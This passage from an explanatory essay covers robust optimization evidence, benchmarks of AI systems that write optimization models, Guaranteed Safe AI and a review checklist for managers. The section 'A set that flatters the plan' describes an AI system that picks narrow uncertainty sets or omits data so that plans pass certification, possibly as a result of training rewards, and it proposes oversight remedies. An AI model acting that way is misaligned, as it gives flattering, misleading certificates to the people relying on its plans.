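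Robust methods can also do worse than ordinary ones on market data. *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control* (2025) compared several investment rules on S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024. Robert Merton's classical rule, which takes the estimated return and volatility as correct, had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.02. Standard robust control averaged −0.22 or −0.24, depending on the settings. A Bayesian rule, which starts from a prior for the unknown return, averaged 0.49 with one prior and 0.66 with another. Guarding against errors in the prior raised these ratios to 0.82 and 1.15.

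Each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.3, so the loss from standard robust control could be due to chance. Combining a prior with robustness beat Merton's rule by a clearer margin, but much of that margin came from the prior alone. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (2025) also reports higher Sharpe ratios from adding robustness to a Bayesian rule. Its method limits extreme estimates before computing the portfolios, which could itself improve the results.

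None of these market tests shows how often a certified bound held. Some methods for choosing the radius do not aim to cover the true distribution. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) sets the radius from a Bayesian posterior and explains that the result is a calibration rule, not a certificate of coverage. Such a certificate would need a far larger ball for the 25 assets in its application. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Expected Value Constraints* (2021) recommends balancing the probability of satisfying a constraint on new data against the value of the objective.

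### Proton therapy and power grids

In proton therapy, the protons release most of their energy just before they stop. If the patient lies a few millimetres out of position, or the protons travel a few percent farther than calculated, the beam can miss part of the tumour or damage a healthy organ. To make a robust plan, planners list such errors, calculate the dose for each, and choose the beam intensities with the best worst case. This list is the uncertainty set, and it is unusually easy to justify because clinics can measure positioning errors and estimate range errors.

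Fredriksson, Forsgren and Hårdemark (2011), in *Minimax optimization for handling range and setup uncertainties in proton therapy*, compared this approach with conventional methods, including safety margins around the tumour. They planned treatments for a lung tumour, a tumour near the spine and a prostate tumour. In all three cases, the robust plan covered the tumour despite the errors and gave less radiation to the nearby healthy organ. They considered only whole scenarios that could physically occur. Taking the worst dose separately at each point would combine errors that cannot occur together, as in the two-period project.

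These doses came from a computer model, so they do not show whether fewer tumours returned or fewer patients had side effects. A clinical test would have to compare patients whose treatments differed in the planning method, whereas trials of protons against X-rays compare types of radiation. The plan's bound also covers only the listed errors. During weeks of treatment, patients can lose weight and tumours can shrink, which changes the beam's path, so clinics may need to repeat the scan and revise the plan.

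In the two-stage problem called unit commitment, power grid operators decide a day ahead which plants to start, then adjust the plants' output once they know demand and wind. In *Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem*, Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues (2013) tested a robust method with a budget set for demand on a model of New England's grid, and compared it with the usual practice of keeping a fixed reserve. On simulated days, the robust method with a suitable budget had lower average costs than the usual practice, and its costs varied much less.

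This is strong evidence that the method can use reserves more efficiently in the model, but weaker evidence that it can do so on a real grid, where forecast errors may have common causes and operators can intervene in ways the model omits. The size of the saving also depends on the price the modeller puts on unmet demand. A test on a real grid would compare costs, shortages and emergency actions under the two methods, adjusting for differences in weather and fuel prices.

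### Worst-group training

In machine learning, a model can have high average accuracy and still fail on a small group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with group DRO, which trains the model to minimize the highest average loss of any group. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups. A mixture's average loss cannot exceed that of its worst group, so the highest group loss is an upper bound for every mixture.

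In one of their tests, an image model had to tell waterbirds from land birds. The background matched the bird in 95% of the training images, and only 56 of the 4,795 images showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy overall but 60% on the worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 77%. Adding a strong penalty on the size of the model's weights raised it to 85%, and overall accuracy stayed around 97%.

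A second test, on recognizing blond hair in photographs of celebrities, shows why a robust training objective does not certify the trained model. With the usual weak penalty, the model trained with group DRO classified essentially every training image correctly in every group, and its worst-case training loss was almost zero. On new images, its accuracy for the worst group was only 41%, no better than with ordinary training. The model had memorized the training images, so its loss on them was weak evidence of how it would perform on new ones. With a strong penalty, accuracy on new images for the worst group rose to 87%.

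The usual statistical guarantees account for memorization by adding a margin large enough to cover every model that training could have produced. For a large neural network, that margin can be too wide to be useful. Methods that guard against altered inputs also usually search only locally for the worst alteration, so even the worst-case loss computed on the training data may be too low.

Testing the finished model on held-out cases avoids both problems for group shifts. With four groups and 1,000 held-out cases from each, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% probability that every group's true error rate is at most 4.7 percentage points above its observed rate. Adding this margin to the highest observed rate gives an upper limit that covers every mixture of the groups. With only 100 cases per group, the margin grows to 14.8 points. This certificate does not depend on how the developers trained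 the model, but they need a new test if they retrain it. It also does not cover new kinds of cases within a group, such as photos from a different camera or of a bird species missing from the data.

Simpler methods often match group DRO, as they matched the robust portfolios. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, discarded or reweighted examples so that all groups counted equally, then trained as usual. Accuracy for the worst group was about as high as with group DRO. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested group DRO and other methods meant to work on new kinds of images, and gave each the same amount of tuning. None beat well-tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

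Both results come from models much smaller than current ones, but they suggest that a robust method can look better than it is if the method it is compared with did not use the same group labels or was tuned less. The two results also cover different shifts. Group DRO is designed for changes in the proportions of known groups, so there is less reason to expect it to help with a group that never appeared in training.

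Language model developers can use DRO to choose training data. In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie, Pham and colleagues used group DRO on a 280-million-parameter model to set the proportions of web text, books, code and other sources. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on this mix in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy on a set of language tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the data set's default proportions. On another data set, the method only matched proportions tuned for the tasks, but it did so without using the tasks. The result supports DRO as a way to choose data, but the larger model has no worst-case guarantee because the worst group for the small model may not be the worst for the large one.

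### What a fair comparison needs

In these tests, moderate robustness often helps when data are scarce or the proportions of known groups change. Large radii usually give decisions that barely use the data, such as equal weights, which can be an improvement if the data are poor enough, as in Chen's simulation. In other problems, such as the shop's order when demand has no limit, the radius makes no difference. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest this may explain why nominal solutions perform surprisingly well in such problems.

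A fair test would give every method the same data and the same amount of tuning. If the robust method can try ten radii, the nominal method should be able to try ten diversification requirements or ten ways of stabilizing its estimates. For portfolios, Chen recommends a comparison with

- equal weights,
- nominal portfolios based on at least two estimates of the covariance,
- a nominal portfolio as diversified as the robust one, and
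- portfolios whose estimates are pulled towards simpler values.

Chen also asks researchers to decide in advance how they will choose the radius and to report trading costs. The third comparison is the most informative because it separates the effect of diversification from any other benefit of the method.

The test data should come from a later period than all the data used for tuning. Shuffling days between the tuning and test sets would let the method learn from the same crisis it is tested on. The data should also include everything that was available at the time, including companies that later failed. One later period is seldom enough, as the reversal between Chen's two periods shows.

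Researchers should record how often the certificate fails. This is straightforward when the bound applies to each case, as with conformal sets. If a bound holds in all of 20 independent cases, we can be 95% confident only that it holds at least 86% of the time. We would need 59 cases without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that it holds at least 95% of the time.

Bounds on an average are harder to check. In Hsieh and Gan's market test, the robust portfolio with the best Sharpe ratio had a volatility of 29% a year, or about 8% a month. At that volatility, five years of monthly returns are enough to estimate the average monthly return only to within about 2 percentage points, so a smaller error in the certificates could go unnoticed.

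Even so, such a record could reveal serious failures. At a radius of 0.01, the worst case barely lowers the growth of an equal split between 476 assets, because a lower return on any one asset has little effect on the total. The method picks the portfolio with the best worst case, so its certified growth cannot be much lower than what equal weights earned in the previous month. If they gained 8% that month, the certificate guarantees expected growth of at least about 5.6% for the next one, even after subtracting the tolerance of 0.001 a day. Few investors would believe that guarantee based on only about 20 days of data, and comparing the monthly certificates with the actual returns would test it directly.

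## When an AI system writes the model and chooses the set

A manager can now describe a planning problem to an AI system in ordinary words, and the system will write the model, choose the uncertainty set, solve the problem and return a plan with a worst-case bound, often in a few minutes. The bound is as easy to check as before, but the manager will find it harder to tell whether the model and the set fit the request, having not seen anyone make those choices.

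### From a request to a certified plan

| Step | What a program can check | What needs someone who knows the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the request into variables, constraints and a cost | The model is complete enough to solve | Whether it includes every real limit and measures the right cost |
| Fill in the numbers | They match the source files | Whether the files are correct and current |
| Choose the uncertainty set | A stated rule gives this set for these data | Whether errors outside the set could happen |
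| Derive the robust version | It has the same worst case as the original model | Nothing more |
| Solve it and report a bound | The multipliers prove the bound | Nothing more |
| Turn the solution into instructions | They match the solution | Whether people can carry them out |

Mistakes in the derivation and the solution are the easiest to catch, because a checker can often compute a plan's worst case directly from the set, as it can for the workshop's budget set.

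### How often AI-written models are right

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, do well on textbook problems. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, lists the best published scores on six collections of optimization problems stated in words. The highest is 97.3%, on 289 linear programs, but the best score is 57% on 100 industrial problems and 31.1% on 190 retail problems with several interacting constraints. Most of the six scores come from one 2025 system, so they probably understate what current models can do. The answer keys are also unreliable. According to the survey, 15% to 54% of the answers are wrong, although people checked the retail answers by hand.

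The task is harder when the problem is large. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes a collection of 223 industrial problems with between a thousand and a million variables, on which AI models specially trained in optimization solved at most 5.5%. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, found that letting one small model run and revise its program raised its average score from 46% to 65%. But running a program mainly reveals crashes and strange results, so it may not reveal that the model misread a sentence in the problem.

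Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OR-License*, tested eleven AI models on 31 tasks from paid consulting projects worth $3.68 million in total. The models received the clients' files and could question a simulated client who knew the business but offered no mathematical advice. A hidden program then checked each plan against the client's requirements. Each model attempted every task five times.

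Grok 4.6 did best in the main comparison, meeting all the requirements in 137 of 155 attempts (88%). GPT-5.6 Sol reached 93% with different supporting software, and the weakest AI model reached 45%. Plans that met the requirements were on average 97% to 101% as good as the experts' plans. The comparison favours the experts, because the researchers used only expert plans that clients had already accepted. AI companies have since released stronger models. Even so, a failure rate of 7% to 12% matters to someone who relies on a certificate, because the proof covers only the optimization model.

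Wang and colleagues also found that programming and delivery mistakes were the largest group of errors for only two of the eleven models. Mistakes in the objective or the treatment of uncertainty made up 69% of Grok 4.6's errors, and mistakes in fixed constraints made up 43% of Claude Opus 5's. *FrontierOR* (2026), which tests models on large problems, reports that a typical mistake is to leave out a capacity limit. Constraint errors were the largest group for Claude Opus 4.6, but programming errors were the largest for the newer Claude Fable 5.

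The models in *OR-License* asked 87% to 98% of their questions before they wrote any solver code. At most 37% of these early questions led to a confirmed fix. Later questions were sometimes much more useful. When Hy4 Preview had a complete plan that had not yet passed its own checks, 71% of its questions led to a fix. It is therefore worth asking an AI system what it is unsure about once it has a draft, as well as at the start.

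### Deriving the robust version

In *Robust and Adaptive Optimization under a Large Language Model Lens*, Bertsimas and Margaritis (2025) gave ChatGPT 3.5 a list of standard rules and asked it to add uncertainty to small linear programs. It often succeeded, but it lost a minus sign while rearranging one constraint. When the uncertainty set was the overlap of a ball and a box, it used the rule for their sum. This second mistake is safe because the sum contains the overlap, but it makes the plan too cautious.

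Two examples presented as successes also contain errors. In one, the user asked for a ball around the coefficients of one constraint and a box around those of another, and ChatGPT swapped them. With a radius of 1 and a plan that sets each of the four variables to 10, the constraint that should have had the box gets a margin of 20 instead of 40. In the other, a diet problem with uncertain food prices, the final program leaves out the radius, which in effect sets it to 1 without telling the user. Its invented data also make every diet infeasible, because getting enough nutrients costs at least $110 and the budget is $50.

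Newer models are much better at the algebra. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models*, generated problems with two to five variables and box, budget or other flat-sided uncertainty sets. GPT-5.4 derived a correct robust version for 90.6% of them, and for 96.9% when given a short list of lessons that another model had drawn from its own mistakes. Their best system solved 26 of 32 problems stated in ordinary words.

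An AI system can also define the set incorrectly. In one *OR-License* task, a bike-sharing company must guard against errors in the probabilities of four equally likely scenarios. The absolute changes in the probabilities may add up to at most 0.35, so at most half of that, 0.175, can move from lower-cost scenarios to higher-cost ones. Suppose the scenarios cost 100, 100, 100 and 200. The nominal average is 125 and the worst case is 142.5. An AI system that lets the full 0.35 move certifies 160, which is valid but too high. One that halves the limit twice certifies 133.75, which is too low. Both programs run normally, so Wang and colleagues have a language model read the code and look for the use of 0.35, though they warn that it can make mistakes too.

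In all of these tests, the instructions specified the set or its type, so the tests do not show how well AI systems choose one. Some researchers have started to study this question. In *Crossroads of Optimization under Uncertainty*, She, Chen and colleagues have AI agents build six types of model for decisions under uncertainty and look for a link between a problem and the type of model that suits it best. *DAOpt* (2025) provides a simulator that tests whether the resulting plans stay feasible on new data.

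### Checking a model without an answer key

A manager with a new problem has no correct answer to compare with. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, instead check the model using the role each number plays in the request. For example, raising a budget can never make the best plan worse, because every plan that fitted the old budget also fits the new one. In one of their examples, raising a budget from 200 to 401 worsened the objective from 3,540 to 3,890, which proves that the model is wrong. Similarly, setting every requirement to zero should reduce the cost to zero.

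These tests flagged none of the correct models in a collection of 326 and caught 56% of the main formulation errors. An earlier method flags a model if an extreme change in one of its numbers moves the result by less than 5%. It flagged 55% of the correct models, because a limit that is not binding has no effect on the result. Li and Hai's tests also caught 40% of the wrong models whose optimal value happened to be right, errors that can't be found by comparing that value with a perfect answer key. A full audit takes about 25 solver calls of a few milliseconds each.

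A model that passes the tests may still be wrong. The tests cannot detect an error in a constraint that doesn't affect the result in any tested case, and most of them miss a number that is wrong by a constant factor, such as minutes entered as hours. They also depend on knowing each number's role, which in practice a language model reads from the request. Among flagged models whose optimal value was right, Li and Hai found that only 23% of the alarms came from real defects. A further consistency check removed most of the false alarms.

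### Several candidate models

*Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models* (Straitouri, Kim and Tambe, 2026) proposes giving the decision maker several optimization models to choose from. A language model writes many candidates for the same request, and the method estimates how likely the language model was to write each one. A second language model, or the same one in a different role, ranks the candidates. They are then added to the portfolio from the top of the ranking down until their probabilities sum to at least 1 − α.

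The portfolio has a guarantee if either the model that ranks candidates or the model that writes them agrees with human judgment. If the ranking matches the one a person would give, a portfolio of k candidates contains exactly the k best. If the ranking is useless but the writer is more likely to produce better candidates, the k best and the portfolio each have a total probability of at least 1 − α under the writer. When α is below one half, the two sets must overlap, so the portfolio contains at least one of the k best.

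In the experiment, GPT-5.4-nano wrote and scored 50 candidates for each of 25 problems. The stronger GPT-5.4, which could see the correct solution, then graded each portfolio by its worst member. Portfolios of two to eight models scored higher on average than random selections of the same size, but the grades do not show how many portfolios contained a correct model. The guarantee does not ensure that a portfolio contains one, since even the best candidate can be wrong.

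Straitouri and colleagues leave the final choice to a person. A more cautious analyst could treat the candidate models as scenarios and require one plan to satisfy them all. Suppose one of four models of the workshop includes the packing station, which can handle only 25 units. The plan to make 30 units fails under that model, and the analyst knows to ask about the station. But if the request never mentioned the station, all four models will probably leave it out.

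### A set that flatters the plan

An AI system that chooses the set can make almost any plan look safe. The table gives the worst-case hours for two of the workshop's plans, for each number of delays the set allows at once. The limit is again 100 hours.

| Delays allowed (Γ) | 10 units of each product | 10, 10 and 8 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 82 |
| 1 | 100 | 92 |
| 2 | 110 | 100 |
| 3 | 115 | 105 |

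The larger plan passes with Γ = 1 and fails with Γ = 2. A system could also make it pass in less visible ways, by leaving a bad month out of the data, treating an uncertain machine time as exact, or assuming that delays are independent.

This can happen without intent to deceive. If developers reward an AI system for cheap plans with valid certificates, training will favour small uncertainty sets. Trying 20 plausible sets and reporting the one with the lowest bound has an effect similar to the optimizer's curse.

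The simplest remedy is for people to approve the set before anyone sees a plan. The AI system can propose ranges, but it should give the source of each one and the reason for limiting how many errors occur together. If no plan passes because the set is too large, people can still change it, as long as they record the change and recompute the bounds for all the plans. Approving the set first does not help if the manager also wants a small set, perhaps because a large order depends on the plan.

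A second party can then look for plausible scenarios that break the plan. A single one is enough to show that the set is too small. For example, if the second and third products have both run late in the same week before, Γ = 1 is too small. Another AI system can do this, but a copy of the system that wrote the model is likely to overlook the same things. Someone who knows the workshop still has to decide whether each scenario could happen.

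Reporting bounds for a range of set sizes, as in the table, makes the choice of Γ visible. Sturt's nominal curves do the same for beliefs about the best achievable result. Neither method reveals an error that lies outside every set in the range.

Logging what happens can help detect a set that is too small. Suppose a set should contain the true data in 95% of weeks. In 20 independent weeks, we would expect the data to fall outside the set once, and the chance of this happening four or more times is about 1.6%. The log should also include weeks when the data fell outside the set but the plan still worked, because it may have worked by luck. Hu suggests similarly comparing the failure risks in a plan's report with how often such plans fail.

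### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that AI systems in general should have to prove that their actions are safe. In their design, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the outside world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

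In the workshop, the machine times and their possible errors are the world model, the 100-hour limit is the specification, and the program that checks the multipliers is part of the verifier. The proposal also allows weaker guarantees, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to develop such tools. It planned world models that would use sets of distributions, much like the ambiguity sets in DRO. Suppose a chemical plant has two safety valves, and each fails 1% of the time when needed. If the failures are independent, both valves fail together once in 10,000 times. If the set allows any dependence, the worst-case probability that both fail is 1%, because a single cause could disable both. A verifier with a limit of one in 1,000 would approve the plant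 only under the independence assumption. The plan also included a monitor that would switch to a simpler backup system when observations no longer fitted the world model.

At the end of 2026, the proposal is still a research agenda, and ARIA's programme has not produced a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system acting in the open world. Verification is the most advanced part because programs can already check proofs exactly for many optimization models. World models and specifications are further behind. In *OR-License*, AI systems misstated the requirements of bounded business tasks even when they could question the client.

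Sceptics doubt that an adequate world model can exist for open-ended tasks. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that proofs apply to symbols, while the gravest threats from AI involve physical and biological systems that nobody can model or measure well enough. A chatbot that advises millions of people is another hard case, because its world model would have to predict how they respond and its specification would need a mathematical definition of harm. An AI system might write the world model, but people would then have to check a model too large to read. A powerful optimizer also tends to find the places where a model is too optimistic, as in the earlier dose example.

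Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious instead of accurate. An automated laboratory does not need to predict the effects of every molecule if the specification allows it to make only molecules on an approved list. They also point to valuable tasks with clear boundaries, such as balancing a power grid or writing software to an exact specification. Testing alone, the usual alternative, gives no bound for untested situations.

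The reply about caution works only if some useful action still passes. For a chatbot, a set that covered every way a reader might respond would probably rule out everything except refusing to answer. The sceptics therefore have the stronger case on open-ended tasks, but the valve example shows that the approach can already be useful for a plant with known components. How much it could reduce the risks of advanced AI depends largely on whether people are willing to confine powerful systems to tasks like running such a plant.

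### A review that a non-specialist can run

A hospital laboratory asks an AI system whether one technician can process four batches of blood samples before a courier leaves, 375 minutes into the shift. The system says yes. In its model, batches A, B, C and D have expected times of 60, 80, 70 and 90 minutes, with possible delays of 20, 30, 25 and 40 minutes. The system assumes that at most two batches run late, and certifies that the work will take at most 370 minutes. The laboratory manager reviews the answer as follows.

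1. *Compare the model with the real job.* The manager asks for a list in plain words of everything the model includes and shows it to the technician. The technician points out that the analyser needs 30 minutes of calibration first, which the request did not mention.
2. *Check the numbers.* The expected times match last month's averages, and no single batch in the past 40 days had a longer delay than the model allows.
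3. *Check the bound.* The batches take 300 minutes on the best guess, and the two longest delays add 70. The proof is therefore correct for the model as written. With calibration the total is 400 minutes, so the plan fails. For a larger model, the manager would run a separate checking program.
4. *Question the set.* The records show that all four batches ran late on three of the 40 days because of a slow chemical. Allowing for this raises the worst case to 445 minutes.
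5. *Make a change with an obvious effect.* The manager asks the system to correct the model and then tries a later courier, which should never reduce the number of batches the technician can finish. A courier at minute zero should leave no time for any batch.
6. *Ask for alternatives.* Postponing any one batch until tomorrow is enough, even if the other three all run late. The worst-case finishing time is 365 minutes without batch A, 335 without B, 350 without C and 315 without D.
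7. *Look for missing goals.* The system recommends postponing A because it has the fewest samples. But A comes from the emergency department, so the manager postpones C, which has the next fewest.
8. *Plan for errors outside the set.* Without C there are 25 minutes to spare in the worst case, so each delay could be about 28% longer than its limit. The manager records the actual times each day and arranges for another laboratory to take the samples if the analyser breaks down.
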